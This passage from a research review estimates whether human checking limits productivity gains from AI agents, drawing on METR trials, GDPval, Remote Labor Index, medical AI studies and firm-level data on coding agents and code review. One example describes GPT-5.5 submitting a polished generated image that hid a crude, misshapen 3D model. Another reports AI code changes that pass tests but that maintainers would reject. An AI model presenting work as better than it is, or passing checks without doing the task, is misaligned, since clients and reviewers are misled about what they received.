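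Feedback should help with agents too, though a firm will probably learn less from each piece. An analyzer's alarms come from fixed rules, so rewording one message or switching off one rule can prevent thousands of bad alarms. An agent's mistakes are more varied. It might misunderstand a tax rule in one pull request, delete a needed file in the next and solve the wrong problem in the third. A reviewer who rejects the first has learned little about the other two. Xiong and Zhang could see where their agent was weak because every vulnerability in the benchmark had a label, but most of the work firms delegate has no such labels.

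Timing is harder to get right with agents. Infer's comments were effective when developers were already thinking about the code. An agent that works alone for several hours returns its work after the person who asked for it has moved on. Smaller pieces of work would arrive while the task was still fresh, but they would interrupt people more often.

Evidence is less conclusive for finished work than for a bug report. A single crash proves that a bug exists, but a program that runs successfully once may still have bugs.

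Ignoring an alarm has no visible consequence, but ignoring an agent's pull request leaves a fault that somebody wanted fixed, and customers may still be complaining about it. This gives reviewers a reason to approve the work. A finished change with passing tests also looks more like an assurance than an alarm, and Liu and Gao's models were much worse at questioning assurances. People may have a similar weakness, since the research Liu and Gao review found that they tend to miss problems an automated aid hasn't flagged. Coverity's users often dismissed reports of real bugs, but people who review agents' work are probably more likely to err by approving bad work.

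## Controlled trials of people working with AI and checking it

Most controlled trials comparing people working with and without AI tested models that are now more than a year old, and few counted the errors people missed.

### Developers who were slower with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average, and forecast how long each would take. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The recorded time included any fixes a colleague asked for in code review.

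Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

Screen recordings of 74 tasks show that developers who could use AI spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, those shares come to about 11 minutes of review and five of waiting. Without that review, the task would still take about 108 minutes, so the review METR identified doesn't fully explain the slowdown. Developers also spent time writing prompts, and METR probably counted some checking as testing and debugging.

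The developers didn't notice that they were slower. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Someone who thinks a 119-minute job took 80 minutes has no reason to stop delegating, so people can't reliably find the break-even point from experience.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed METR's data and found the result less certain than it looks. A method better suited to so few developers gives an interval for the effect that just includes zero. The size of the effect also depends on what is measured. AI added 19% to the time for a typical task but 24% to total hours, because task times varied more when developers used AI. Since each developer did each task only once, the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks.

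The trial's closest measure of missed errors is the time developers spent on fixes after code review. This time averaged 14.9 minutes per task with AI and 9.7 minutes without, a difference that could be due to chance.

These developers were also hard to help because they knew their code very well and could do tasks quickly by hand, which left little time for checking AI's work. Becker and colleagues found signs that this familiarity, along with the size and age of the projects, contributed to the slowdown. They thought AI might well save time on new projects or unfamiliar code.

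### Why the follow-up couldn't give a current figure

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers both estimates unreliable and thinks the real time saving was probably larger.

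The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and two that take two hours with AI and 20 without. AI would save 36 of the 56 hours that all ten tasks take without it. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no saving.

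The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 for the second trial, which probably made people less willing to do tasks without AI.

Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some ran several agents at once. If a developer supervises three agents for an hour, each task takes an hour by the clock but only about 20 minutes of the developer's time. The cost of delegation depends on the second figure, which developers found hard to report.

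METR is considering other designs, such as giving everyone the same tasks, or assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. The second option would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more of them might refuse to take part. Surveys are cheaper, and METR (2026) ran one in May, but warned that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Developers in the first trial misjudged their own speedup by about 40 percentage points.

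### GDPval: from 90 times as fast to 1.12

OpenAI's *GDPval* avoids the problem of reluctant participants because nobody has to work both with and without AI. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks from 44 occupations, and experts in each field compared the results with a professional's work without being told which was which. Across the 220 tasks used for the speed estimates, a professional took an average of 404 minutes to do a task, and an expert took an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's version.

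Patwardhan and colleagues then calculated how long the work would take if a professional tried the model once, reviewed the result and redid the task by hand if it wasn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − *w*) × time by hand

Here *w* is the win rate, the share of tasks on which experts preferred the model's work to the professional's. This is the earlier formula for a single task, assuming that the check catches every error and that every repair means starting over.

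GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the professionals and had a win rate of 39%. With review and rework included, using it made the professionals only 1.12 times as fast, and the cost advantage fell from 474 times to 1.18 times. With GPT-4o, an older model with a 12.5% win rate, professionals would have been slower than working alone. Review takes 27% as long as the task, so a model has to succeed on a little more than 27% of tasks to save time.

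Retrying the model until it succeeds raises GPT-5's speedup to 1.39 times, but only if a failed task is as likely as any other to succeed next time. If GPT-5 always succeeded on the same 39% of tasks and always failed on the rest, every retry would waste another review. METR's finding that agents fail every time on some tasks suggests that reality lies between these two cases. However, a professional could improve the instructions after each failure, and would probably review the second version faster.

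The next table repeats the calculation for better models, with one attempt per task and GPT-5's generation time of about 4.5 minutes.

| Success rate | Speedup with 109 minutes of review | Speedup with half as much review |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 60% | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 2.1 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 2.6 times | 4.1 times |
| 100% | 3.6 times | 6.8 times |

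Raising the model's success rate from 39% to 90% more than doubles the speedup. From there, halving the review time helps more than raising the success rate to 100%, giving a speedup of 4.1 times instead of 3.6.

The published speedup for GPT-5 is probably too low, because work can lose to a professional's and still be usable. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing work, they most often judged it acceptable but worse than the professional's. They judged it unfit for use in only about 29% of ratings. If professionals redid only the unfit work, they would redo about 18% of all tasks, and the speedup would be about 2.2 times.

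The formula also includes time for reviewing the model's work but not the professional's, although many firms would check both. If both get a 109-minute review, GPT-5's speedup rises from 1.12 to 1.2 times, and a perfect model's from 3.6 to 4.5. A firm should count only the checking it wouldn't have done anyway.

Missed errors would reduce the gain. Raters judged GPT-5's losing work catastrophic about 3% of the time, for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer, which amounts to up to 2% of all its work. If reviewers missed one in ten of these, about one task in 500 would end in a catastrophe. GPT-5 saves 44 minutes a task under the published formula, or about 370 hours over 500 tasks, so a catastrophe that did more damage than those hours are worth would cancel the saving.

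GDPval's tasks also come with complete instructions. In an office, somebody has to write them, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers left out some of the context.

### Remote Labor Index: how fast success rates are rising

GPT-5's 39% is more than a year old, and *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how quickly success rates have changed since. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis, which took the freelancers an average of 28.9 hours each. Human judges compare an agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

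In October 2025, the best agent had a pass rate of 2.5% on projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for the company's newest model.

The table shows how long a client could spend checking an average project before delegation stopped saving time. It excludes the agent's fee and assumes the client would have to redo any failed project from scratch.

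| Best agent | Success rate | Break-even checking time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 43 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 4.6 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 11.9 hours |

In 2025, a client who needed two hours to check a project would have lost time by delegating it, but a year later the same client would save almost ten hours on average. Far more projects are now worth delegating, even though checking them takes no less time.

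The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates on this benchmark stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took the freelancers longer, whereas on METR's software tasks agents fail more often as tasks get longer. The models couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes. If this holds for other kinds of work, long projects could be the best ones to delegate, provided that checking them doesn't take proportionally longer.

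The judges probably have an easier job than a real client, because they can compare the agent's work with a finished professional version. They still have to look closely. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator. The picture was supposed to show a 3D model, but the actual model was crude and misshapen, and a client would have had to open the model file to find out.

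Success rates also depend on the standard used to judge the work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Fable 5.2 and five other models still fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Progress is uneven across tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls Fable 5.2's gain on the Remote Labor Index large and important, but notes that it still trailed Claude Opus 5.5 on a version of GDPval.

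### How many errors people catch

GDPval's formula assumes that reviewers catch every error, but people reading for errors miss many of them. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter et al., 2008) reports a trial with about 600 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. The researchers put nine major errors into each of several papers. Reviewers found fewer than three on average in the first paper, and training helped only slightly.

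People can do worse with AI than without it when the AI is wrong. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem that they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, though it looked like ordinary consulting work. Lijo gives the results:

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

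The last group saved the most time, 11.5 minutes per consultant, but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred. That is 47 minutes saved for each extra wrong answer, so the AI was worth using on this problem only if correcting a wrong answer took less time than that. On tasks that GPT-4 did well, consultants with AI were 25% faster and did better work, so the risk was not knowing which kind of task they had.

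The experiment can't show whether the consultants trusted GPT-4 too much or had little reason to check its output, since a mistake in an experiment matters far less than a mistake in work for a client.

Lijo models how long a sensible person would check. As in Huang and colleagues' model, each extra minute of checking achieves less than the last:

chance of finding a fault that is there = 1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

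where *V* is the checking time and κ is the average time it takes to find a fault. A sensible checker stops when another minute would save less than a minute's worth of damage. Suppose faults take five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and an escaped error costs 600. Finding a fault then saves 590 minutes, and the checker should stop once the chance that a fault remains has fallen to 5/590, or about 0.85%.

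If the agent is wrong 10% of the time, checking takes about 12 minutes. If it is wrong 2% of the time, checking takes about four. In both cases, 0.85% of the outputs contain an error that checking misses. A better agent therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it is so reliable that checking isn't worthwhile. Easier checking does reduce missed errors. If people could find faults in half the time, only about 0.42% of outputs would contain a missed error.

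Suppose the agent is wrong 10% of the time but the checker believes it is wrong 1% of the time. The checker stops after less than a minute, and 8.5% of the outputs contain an error the checker missed. This seems to save about 12 minutes a task, but once the extra errors are counted, the net loss averages 33 minutes a task. If the agent were wrong 1% of the time and the checker believed 10%, the misjudgment would waste only about seven minutes a task.

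Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs against company filings. Thirty per cent of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer had the true error rate, no errors got through. When its instructions instead gave a rate of 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and nine briefs went out with a wrong figure. It corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so all the misses came from lines it had not looked up. A warning that the stated error rate was unverified made little difference. The experiment did not test whether people behave the same way, but the consultants' results would be consistent with that.

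### Advice and triage in medicine

Doctors can rely on AI too little as well as too much. Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists an AI's predictions for chest X-rays and found that this didn't improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated its opinion as independent of theirs, although both came from the same image. If a radiologist and an AI each put the chance of disease at 70% because of the same shadow, the shadow is still one piece of evidence. A radiologist who started at even odds and counted it twice would arrive at 84%.

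*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) found the opposite mistake, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In the study, 27 radiologists rated breast scans shown with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, they rated about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group got only about 20% right, and even the most experienced got only about 45%.

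Some doctors benefit from AI's advice without saving time. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Lijo cites, doctors with AI took about two minutes longer per case but scored 6.5 percentage points higher on diagnostic and treatment reasoning.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI can be corrected, giving a case to either the AI or a radiologist is usually better than having them work on it together. A Swedish breast screening trial with about 106,000 women tried a related approach. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software rated each scan's risk, then sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. The radiologists could also see what the software had marked, so the trial can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of the sorting.

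Interim results showed a 44% reduction in readings, from 200 per hundred scans to about 112, so roughly one scan in eight got a second reader. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group without AI, and the AI group had no more false alarms than the other.

Unlike METR's trials and GDPval, this trial counted escaped errors directly. It followed the women and recorded cancers diagnosed between screenings. The AI group had 12% fewer of these cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that AI made screening safer is therefore weaker than the detection rates suggest, but there is no sign that less reading led to more missed cancers.

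Errors are much easier to measure in screening than in one-off projects, because screening repeats the same task thousands of times and later diagnoses reveal many of the mistakes.

As long as a radiologist reads every scan, AI can reduce the reading by at most half, and the Swedish programme was already close to that limit. To reduce it further, the programme would have to let the software clear some scans without a radiologist, which this trial didn't test.

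## What happened to output in firms that adopted coding agents

Because many developers now refuse to work without AI, economists have turned to records of past work. Three studies from 2026 use such records to follow code written with AI through review, and two of them follow it on to finished software. All three found that people submit more code with agents, but their results differ on how much more and on what happened to that code in review.

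### How to separate the effect of agents from everything else

A firm's output can rise for reasons unrelated to agents, such as a new product. A difference-in-differences study allows for this by comparing the change in output among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period. Suppose firm A adopts agents in January, and its monthly pull requests rise from 100 to 150. Firm B doesn't adopt them, and its pull requests rise from 100 to 120. The estimated effect is 50 − 20, or 30 pull requests a month.

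A study of firms that adopt at different times has a "staggered" design. A firm that adopts in June can serve as a comparison for one that adopted in January, but only until June.

An event study lines up the records by time since adoption instead of calendar date, and estimates the effect for each week or month before and after. The estimates from before adoption show whether future adopters were already pulling ahead, in which case something other than agents was probably raising their output.

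Both methods assume that, without the agents, adopters' output would have followed the same path as the comparison group's. If a firm bought agents because it was about to start a big project, the estimate wrongly includes the extra work from that project in the agents' effect.

A comparison group can change the conclusion completely. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers on public projects before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, which looks like carelessness brought on by agents. But reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers on projects without agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to a wider trend. (Private use of AI could still be part of that trend.)

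### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining their public activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used AI tools. It covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that finish a task alone.

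Developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately, which makes them a poor comparison group. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. The two had to be similarly active on the adoption date and over the previous 12 weeks. Anything else that changed between the two years could look like an effect of AI, so they ran the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI as a check. They also found that adopters and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption.

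The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three generations of tools. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a numbered version of the software that people can install.

| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
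| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller increases in projects and releases to human bottlenecks at later stages, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps.

But much of the decline happens before any colleague reviews the code. The effect drops from 17.3 times to 2.5 times by the time developers submit a pull request. Some of that drop may occur only because agents write long-winded code or developers throw a lot of it away. The later drop, from 2.5 to 1.3, covers review, but also testing, packaging and deciding when to publish.

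Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain of stages, each combining the previous stage's output with human effort. The pattern of shrinking effects is consistent with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 at each stage. In the CES function from the economic models above, an elasticity that low sets a hard limit on output.

A single drop in growth between two stages couldn't establish such a ceiling. If 2.5 times as many pull requests lead to 1.3 times as many releases with the same human effort, very different elasticities of substitution between pull requests and human effort fit both figures equally well, as long as the weight on pull requests changes too.

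| Elasticity | Weight on pull requests | Releases if pull requests were unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 1.34 times |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1.62 times |
| 1 | 0.29 | no limit |

Demirer and colleagues have far more evidence than this, covering several stages and three generations of tools, but their estimate still depends on the assumption that scarce human effort causes the decline. A project with one release a month could put twice as many improvements into each release without changing its release count, and in the model that would look like a bottleneck.

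The study therefore fits the weak-link idea behind claim (b), that reviewers' limited hours cap a firm's output, but it doesn't identify review as the weak link. It also follows individual developers, mostly on public projects, and leaves out the software that many firms write for internal use.

### More code and slower review

Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) comes closer to testing (b), because its data cover both review and finished work inside firms. The data come from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. The software links code changes on GitHub to issues in Jira, which are entries for jobs to be done. A firm marks an issue as resolved once the code for it is in use. Chen and Stratton compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times, partly because their security and legal checks took different amounts of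 time.

News reports in October 2026 covered the 4 August version of the paper. Slashdot's headline, *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), was typical but overstated the result. Chen and Stratton found a small increase in resolved issues that could have been due to chance. They ruled out an increase of more than 12%, but not one of 5% or 10%.

The results in the paper's 14 November update are higher throughout (Woodruff, 2026, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*).

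| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | not significant, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline |

The five extra months may matter a lot because agents were improving and spreading quickly. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents drafted 17% of pull requests on GitHub in March and more than 40% in September. Better agents could explain why the new estimate for finished work is above the old upper limit. However, the set of firms also changed, and because the new estimate is borderline, the true effect could still be close to zero. The evidence suggests that finished work probably rose, but by less than half as much as the number of pull requests.

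Review became much slower. The time from submitting a pull request to getting it approved rose by 56.1%. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself took 58.5% longer.

Pull requests probably spent most of that extra time waiting. If reviewers had put 58.5% more work into each of 35.7% more pull requests, their total work would have more than doubled. Chen and Stratton estimate that review labour rose by 43.4%, which is only about 6% more per pull request. A review can stay open for days while the author makes corrections and the reviewer does something else.

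Coding labour fell by 22.7% over the same period. If all of that time went into review, developers must have started with about 1.9 hours of coding for each hour of review and ended up spending almost equal time on each.

This is good evidence that review was a bottleneck, but it hadn't capped the firms' output. They moved people into review, and finished work seems to have kept rising. If claim (a), that checking takes more time than delegation saves, were true of most tasks, delegation would have lost time on average. The results don't suggest that it did, but they can't rule out losses on particular tasks, because Chen and Stratton measured whole firms.

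Chen and Stratton also simulate what could happen by 2031. If review keeps its present pace, software output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Over five years, these increases equal growth of about 10% and 35% a year, and output in the second scenario ends up 2.8 times as high as in the first.

The levelling off is a ceiling of the kind (b) describes, but it is a result of the model, not something the firms have experienced. It depends on review staying necessary and not getting faster, neither of which is certain over five years. The large gap between the scenarios gives firms a strong reason to change both. Woodruff worries that they will do so by approving changes without understanding them, which would look the same as faster review in a firm's statistics.

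### One company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

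He et al. analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Little changed when the target was announced. Pull requests per developer rose by about 12% when each person started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. By April 2026, ten months after the announcement, pull requests per developer had nearly doubled.

AI use may not account for all of that increase. Early adopters were already much more productive than their colleagues before they had the tools, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output with that developer's own past output. Removing changes that affected everyone in the same month then reduced the estimated gain from two times to 1.5 times. The difference may reflect other changes at the company, or benefits of AI that reached everyone at once, such as better models, which this method can't separate from those other changes.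 The 1.5 figure may also be too high, because developers chose how heavily to use AI, and someone with a lot to build in a given month might use it more and submit more code anyway.

Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since pull requests became larger and a greater share of them added features or fixed bugs. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

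The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing more pull requests than people were. When people reviewed a change, they increasingly approved it without comment.

Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, stayed flat, and so did fixes after merging. A flat rate still means more errors in total. If 2% of changes are bad enough to revert, a company that goes from 1,000 changes a month to 2,000 goes from 20 reverts to 40. It also gets 980 more changes that nobody reverts, so on this measure the gain is much larger than the increase in errors. But reverts undercount escaped errors because they miss faults that nobody has noticed yet. They also don't measure whether anyone still understands the code well enough to repair it next year.

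The company's experience counts against a strict version of (b). Merged output doubled despite reviewers' limited hours, because people read less closely and software did more of the checking. But the amount of work people reviewed carefully may well have hit a limit.

The results also weakly support claim (a). The gain was largest in code projects created since 2022, and there was almost none in older ones. Instructing an agent, checking its work and repairing it may take up most of the time saved on old code, which would fit METR's finding that developers were slower with AI on large, mature projects. He and colleagues didn't measure the time each task took, so other explanations are possible.

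### Why one company gained more than most

The difference between the studies is smaller than it first seems. The fairest comparison is between pull requests and pull requests.

| | Demirer and colleagues | Chen and Stratton | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopted | Individual developers on GitHub | 655 firms | Developers at one firm |
| Pull requests | +150% | +36% | +50% linked to AI use, about +100% in all |
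| Finished work | Releases +30% | Resolved issues +14% | Not measured |
| Review | Not measured directly | 56% longer to approval | Twice the load per reviewer |

Nobody has shown that the company in He and colleagues' study doubled its finished work. If resolved issues rose with pull requests there at the same rate as in Chen and Stratton's firms, a 50% increase in pull requests would mean about 19% more resolved issues. That would be a good result, but ordinary compared with those of the other 655 firms.

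Part of the remaining gap comes from who counts as an adopter. Chen and Stratton count a whole firm as soon as it adopts a tool, even if many of its engineers don't use it, whereas He et al. date adoption from each developer's usage records. If half of a firm's engineers use agents and each submits 60% more pull requests, the firm's total rises by only 30%.

The company was also unusually favourable to AI. It gave developers unlimited use and many months to learn, and He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than an industry average. The company also let automated review take over much of the checking. According to Woodruff, 79.1% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's data had also adopted AI review tools, but people at those firms still did most of the reviewing.

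Choosing merged pull requests as the target may also have raised their number. A reviewer who knows the company is counting merges has a reason to approve a doubtful change, which increases the count without improving the software.

Results from the same coding agent can vary a great deal between code projects. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests take to resolve lies between repositories (project codebases), after allowing for the agent, the pull request and the repository's visible features. The differences are larger for agents than for people. Where waits run to several hours, an agent's pull request typically waits about 2.8 times as long in a slow repository (one standard deviation slower than average) as in an average one, while a person's waits about 2.2 times as long. Slow review habits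 are therefore a bigger disadvantage for a firm when agents submit the work.

### Why review slows down

The delays in Chen and Stratton's data could come from more pull requests, worse ones, or stricter rules about who may approve them, and each cause calls for a different remedy. A firm with too many pull requests needs more reviewing hours, but extra hours do little if only one person can approve them.

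**Volume.** Even a modest increase in work can cause long delays when reviewers are already busy. In the simplest model of a queue, pull requests arrive at random and one reviewer handles them in turn. The average time to approval, in weeks, is

time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity is how many the reviewer could handle in a week. With a capacity of 20 and ten arrivals, approval takes a tenth of a week on average. If arrivals rise by 35.7%, the time rises by about 56%, almost exactly the increase that Chen and Stratton found. If the reviewer had started with 14 arrivals a week instead of ten, the same percentage increase would make approval take six times as long.

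Something like this seems to have happened at Assembled, a software company. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang 2026) reports that the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after the company adopted agents. Engineers opened more pull requests but merged only slightly more of them. Assembled then built an automated reviewer to approve low-risk changes, and Wang calls the early results very promising. If merges rise as a result, that would be direct evidence for (b), because it would mean a shortage of review had been limiting output.

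**Draft quality.** Comments per change rose by 38.6%, and a larger share of changes needed revision, which higher volume alone can't easily explain. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the August version, adds that requests for changes nearly doubled per pull request while the size of pull requests stayed flat. If that is right, reviewers weren't finding more problems simply because each pull request contained more code.

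Agents also produce many weak drafts in real use. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of about 18,000 sessions with coding agents on public projects, found that only 59.4% of the code agents wrote ended up in commits. When agents wrote at least 99% of the code, commits introduced 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines as code that people wrote themselves. A static analyzer counted the vulnerabilities, so some are probably false positives, and people may give agents different kinds of work than they do by hand.

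However, comments can increase without the code getting worse, because automated reviewers add their own. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers wrote about half of all comments. But Woodruff reports that people still wrote most of the comments in Chen and Stratton's firms, so automated reviewers are unlikely to explain the whole increase there.

Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly in those firms. Woodruff takes this as a sign that reviewers were catching the extra faults and sending them back. That is plausible, and it would mean part of the delay was useful. But the data don't include outages, and firms that pay to monitor their engineering teams may be more disciplined than most.

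Chen and Stratton interviewed 21 engineers, one of whom described outages at work caused by AI-generated code. That engineer's employer now requires a senior engineer to approve all such code. Pipeline Mag describes another interview, with a junior engineer who had only one colleague with permission to approve changes on their project. That colleague reviewed the work about once a week, so a change that needed two rounds of corrections could take three weeks even if reading it took half an hour.

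The two interviews suggest that the limit may be permission to approve rather than reviewers' time, though they can't show how common such rules are. Familiarity with the code also limits review. In Chen and Stratton's data, reviewers who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, so engineers moved in from another team would help only after they had learned it.

Most likely, volume and draft quality both contributed. A firm could separate them by comparing agent-written and human-written pull requests that reach the same reviewers in the same week. A long queue would delay both kinds. Poor drafts would add rounds of correction mainly to the agents' work, and a new approval rule would cause a sudden jump on the day it took effect.

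### Whether more software is worth more

Resolved issues are a better measure of value than lines of code, because each issue is a job that somebody wanted done. But issues range in size from fixing a spelling mistake to a month of work. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time after firms adopted AI. The count is therefore unlikely to miss a large gain from engineers resolving bigger issues. It does miss useful work that nobody listed as an issue, such as a small tool that a developer would never have had time to write by hand.

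A firm could also profit by producing the same software with fewer people. The August version found no sign that firms did this. Chen and Stratton could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total employment after they adopted agents. The estimate for engineers was much less precise, and they could not rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

Choosing what to build also limits output, and agents may have moved some of that work into review. Harjot Gill, who runs a company that sells AI code review, told Kerner that product managers used to select ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive. Now anyone can turn an idea into code, so reviewers have to do the selecting. Suppose a team has 100 ideas, of which 40 are worth having. Reviewers read 40 pull requests if a manager picks those ideas first, but 100 if agents build everything. Review then looks like the bottleneck,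 although the extra work comes from not rejecting the other 60 ideas earlier, when each would have taken a few minutes.

Organisations can also hold up code that has passed review. An MIT Sloan article about Demirer and colleagues' study describes AI speeding up one stage of work while manual decision-making delays the next. Faster review wouldn't help much if a launch has to wait for a monthly meeting.

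All three studies cover only software, so they cannot test claim (c), that human checking capacity limits growth in the whole economy. The movement of labour from coding to review is one of the changes we would expect if (c) were true.

A shortage of users can also limit what new software is worth. Demirer and colleagues tracked new products in Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading free programs. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply at Apple and Chrome, less at Google Play and hardly at all at SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't increase on any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience.

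Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or whether people need more time to find them. If the apps are poor, better checking before launch might have improved some and stopped others. If people haven't found them yet, the limit is users' time and attention, and easier verification would only add more apps competing for them.

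## Substitutes for human checking: tests, proofs, AI reviewers and track records

A firm short of review time can hand some checking to automated tests, machine-checked proofs or AI reviewers. It can also stop checking every output once an agent has a good enough record. These substitutes save human time, but people still have to decide what to test or prove, catch what AI reviewers miss, and notice when a good record no longer applies.

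### Code that passes its tests

Many code changes pass their tests but still aren't fit to use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models from 2024 and 2025. Most of the changes had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the same projects had already merged.

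Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than its predecessor but had hardly any more changes accepted, because maintainers rejected many of the additional passing changes for poor code quality. Rejections for poor quality matter most if people will have to maintain the code. METR notes that maintainers' standards may change as agents write and review more of the code.

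The choice of judge also greatly affects time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests, but eight minutes when graded by the maintainers.

The agents had one attempt each and couldn't respond to feedback, whereas a human contributor could. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. Newer models also do better. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a benchmark from the AI company Cognition that tests whether a maintainer would merge a change. Digital Applied (2026) reports pass rates on the benchmark's hardest tasks of 14.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 30.2% for the newer Claude Fable 5.

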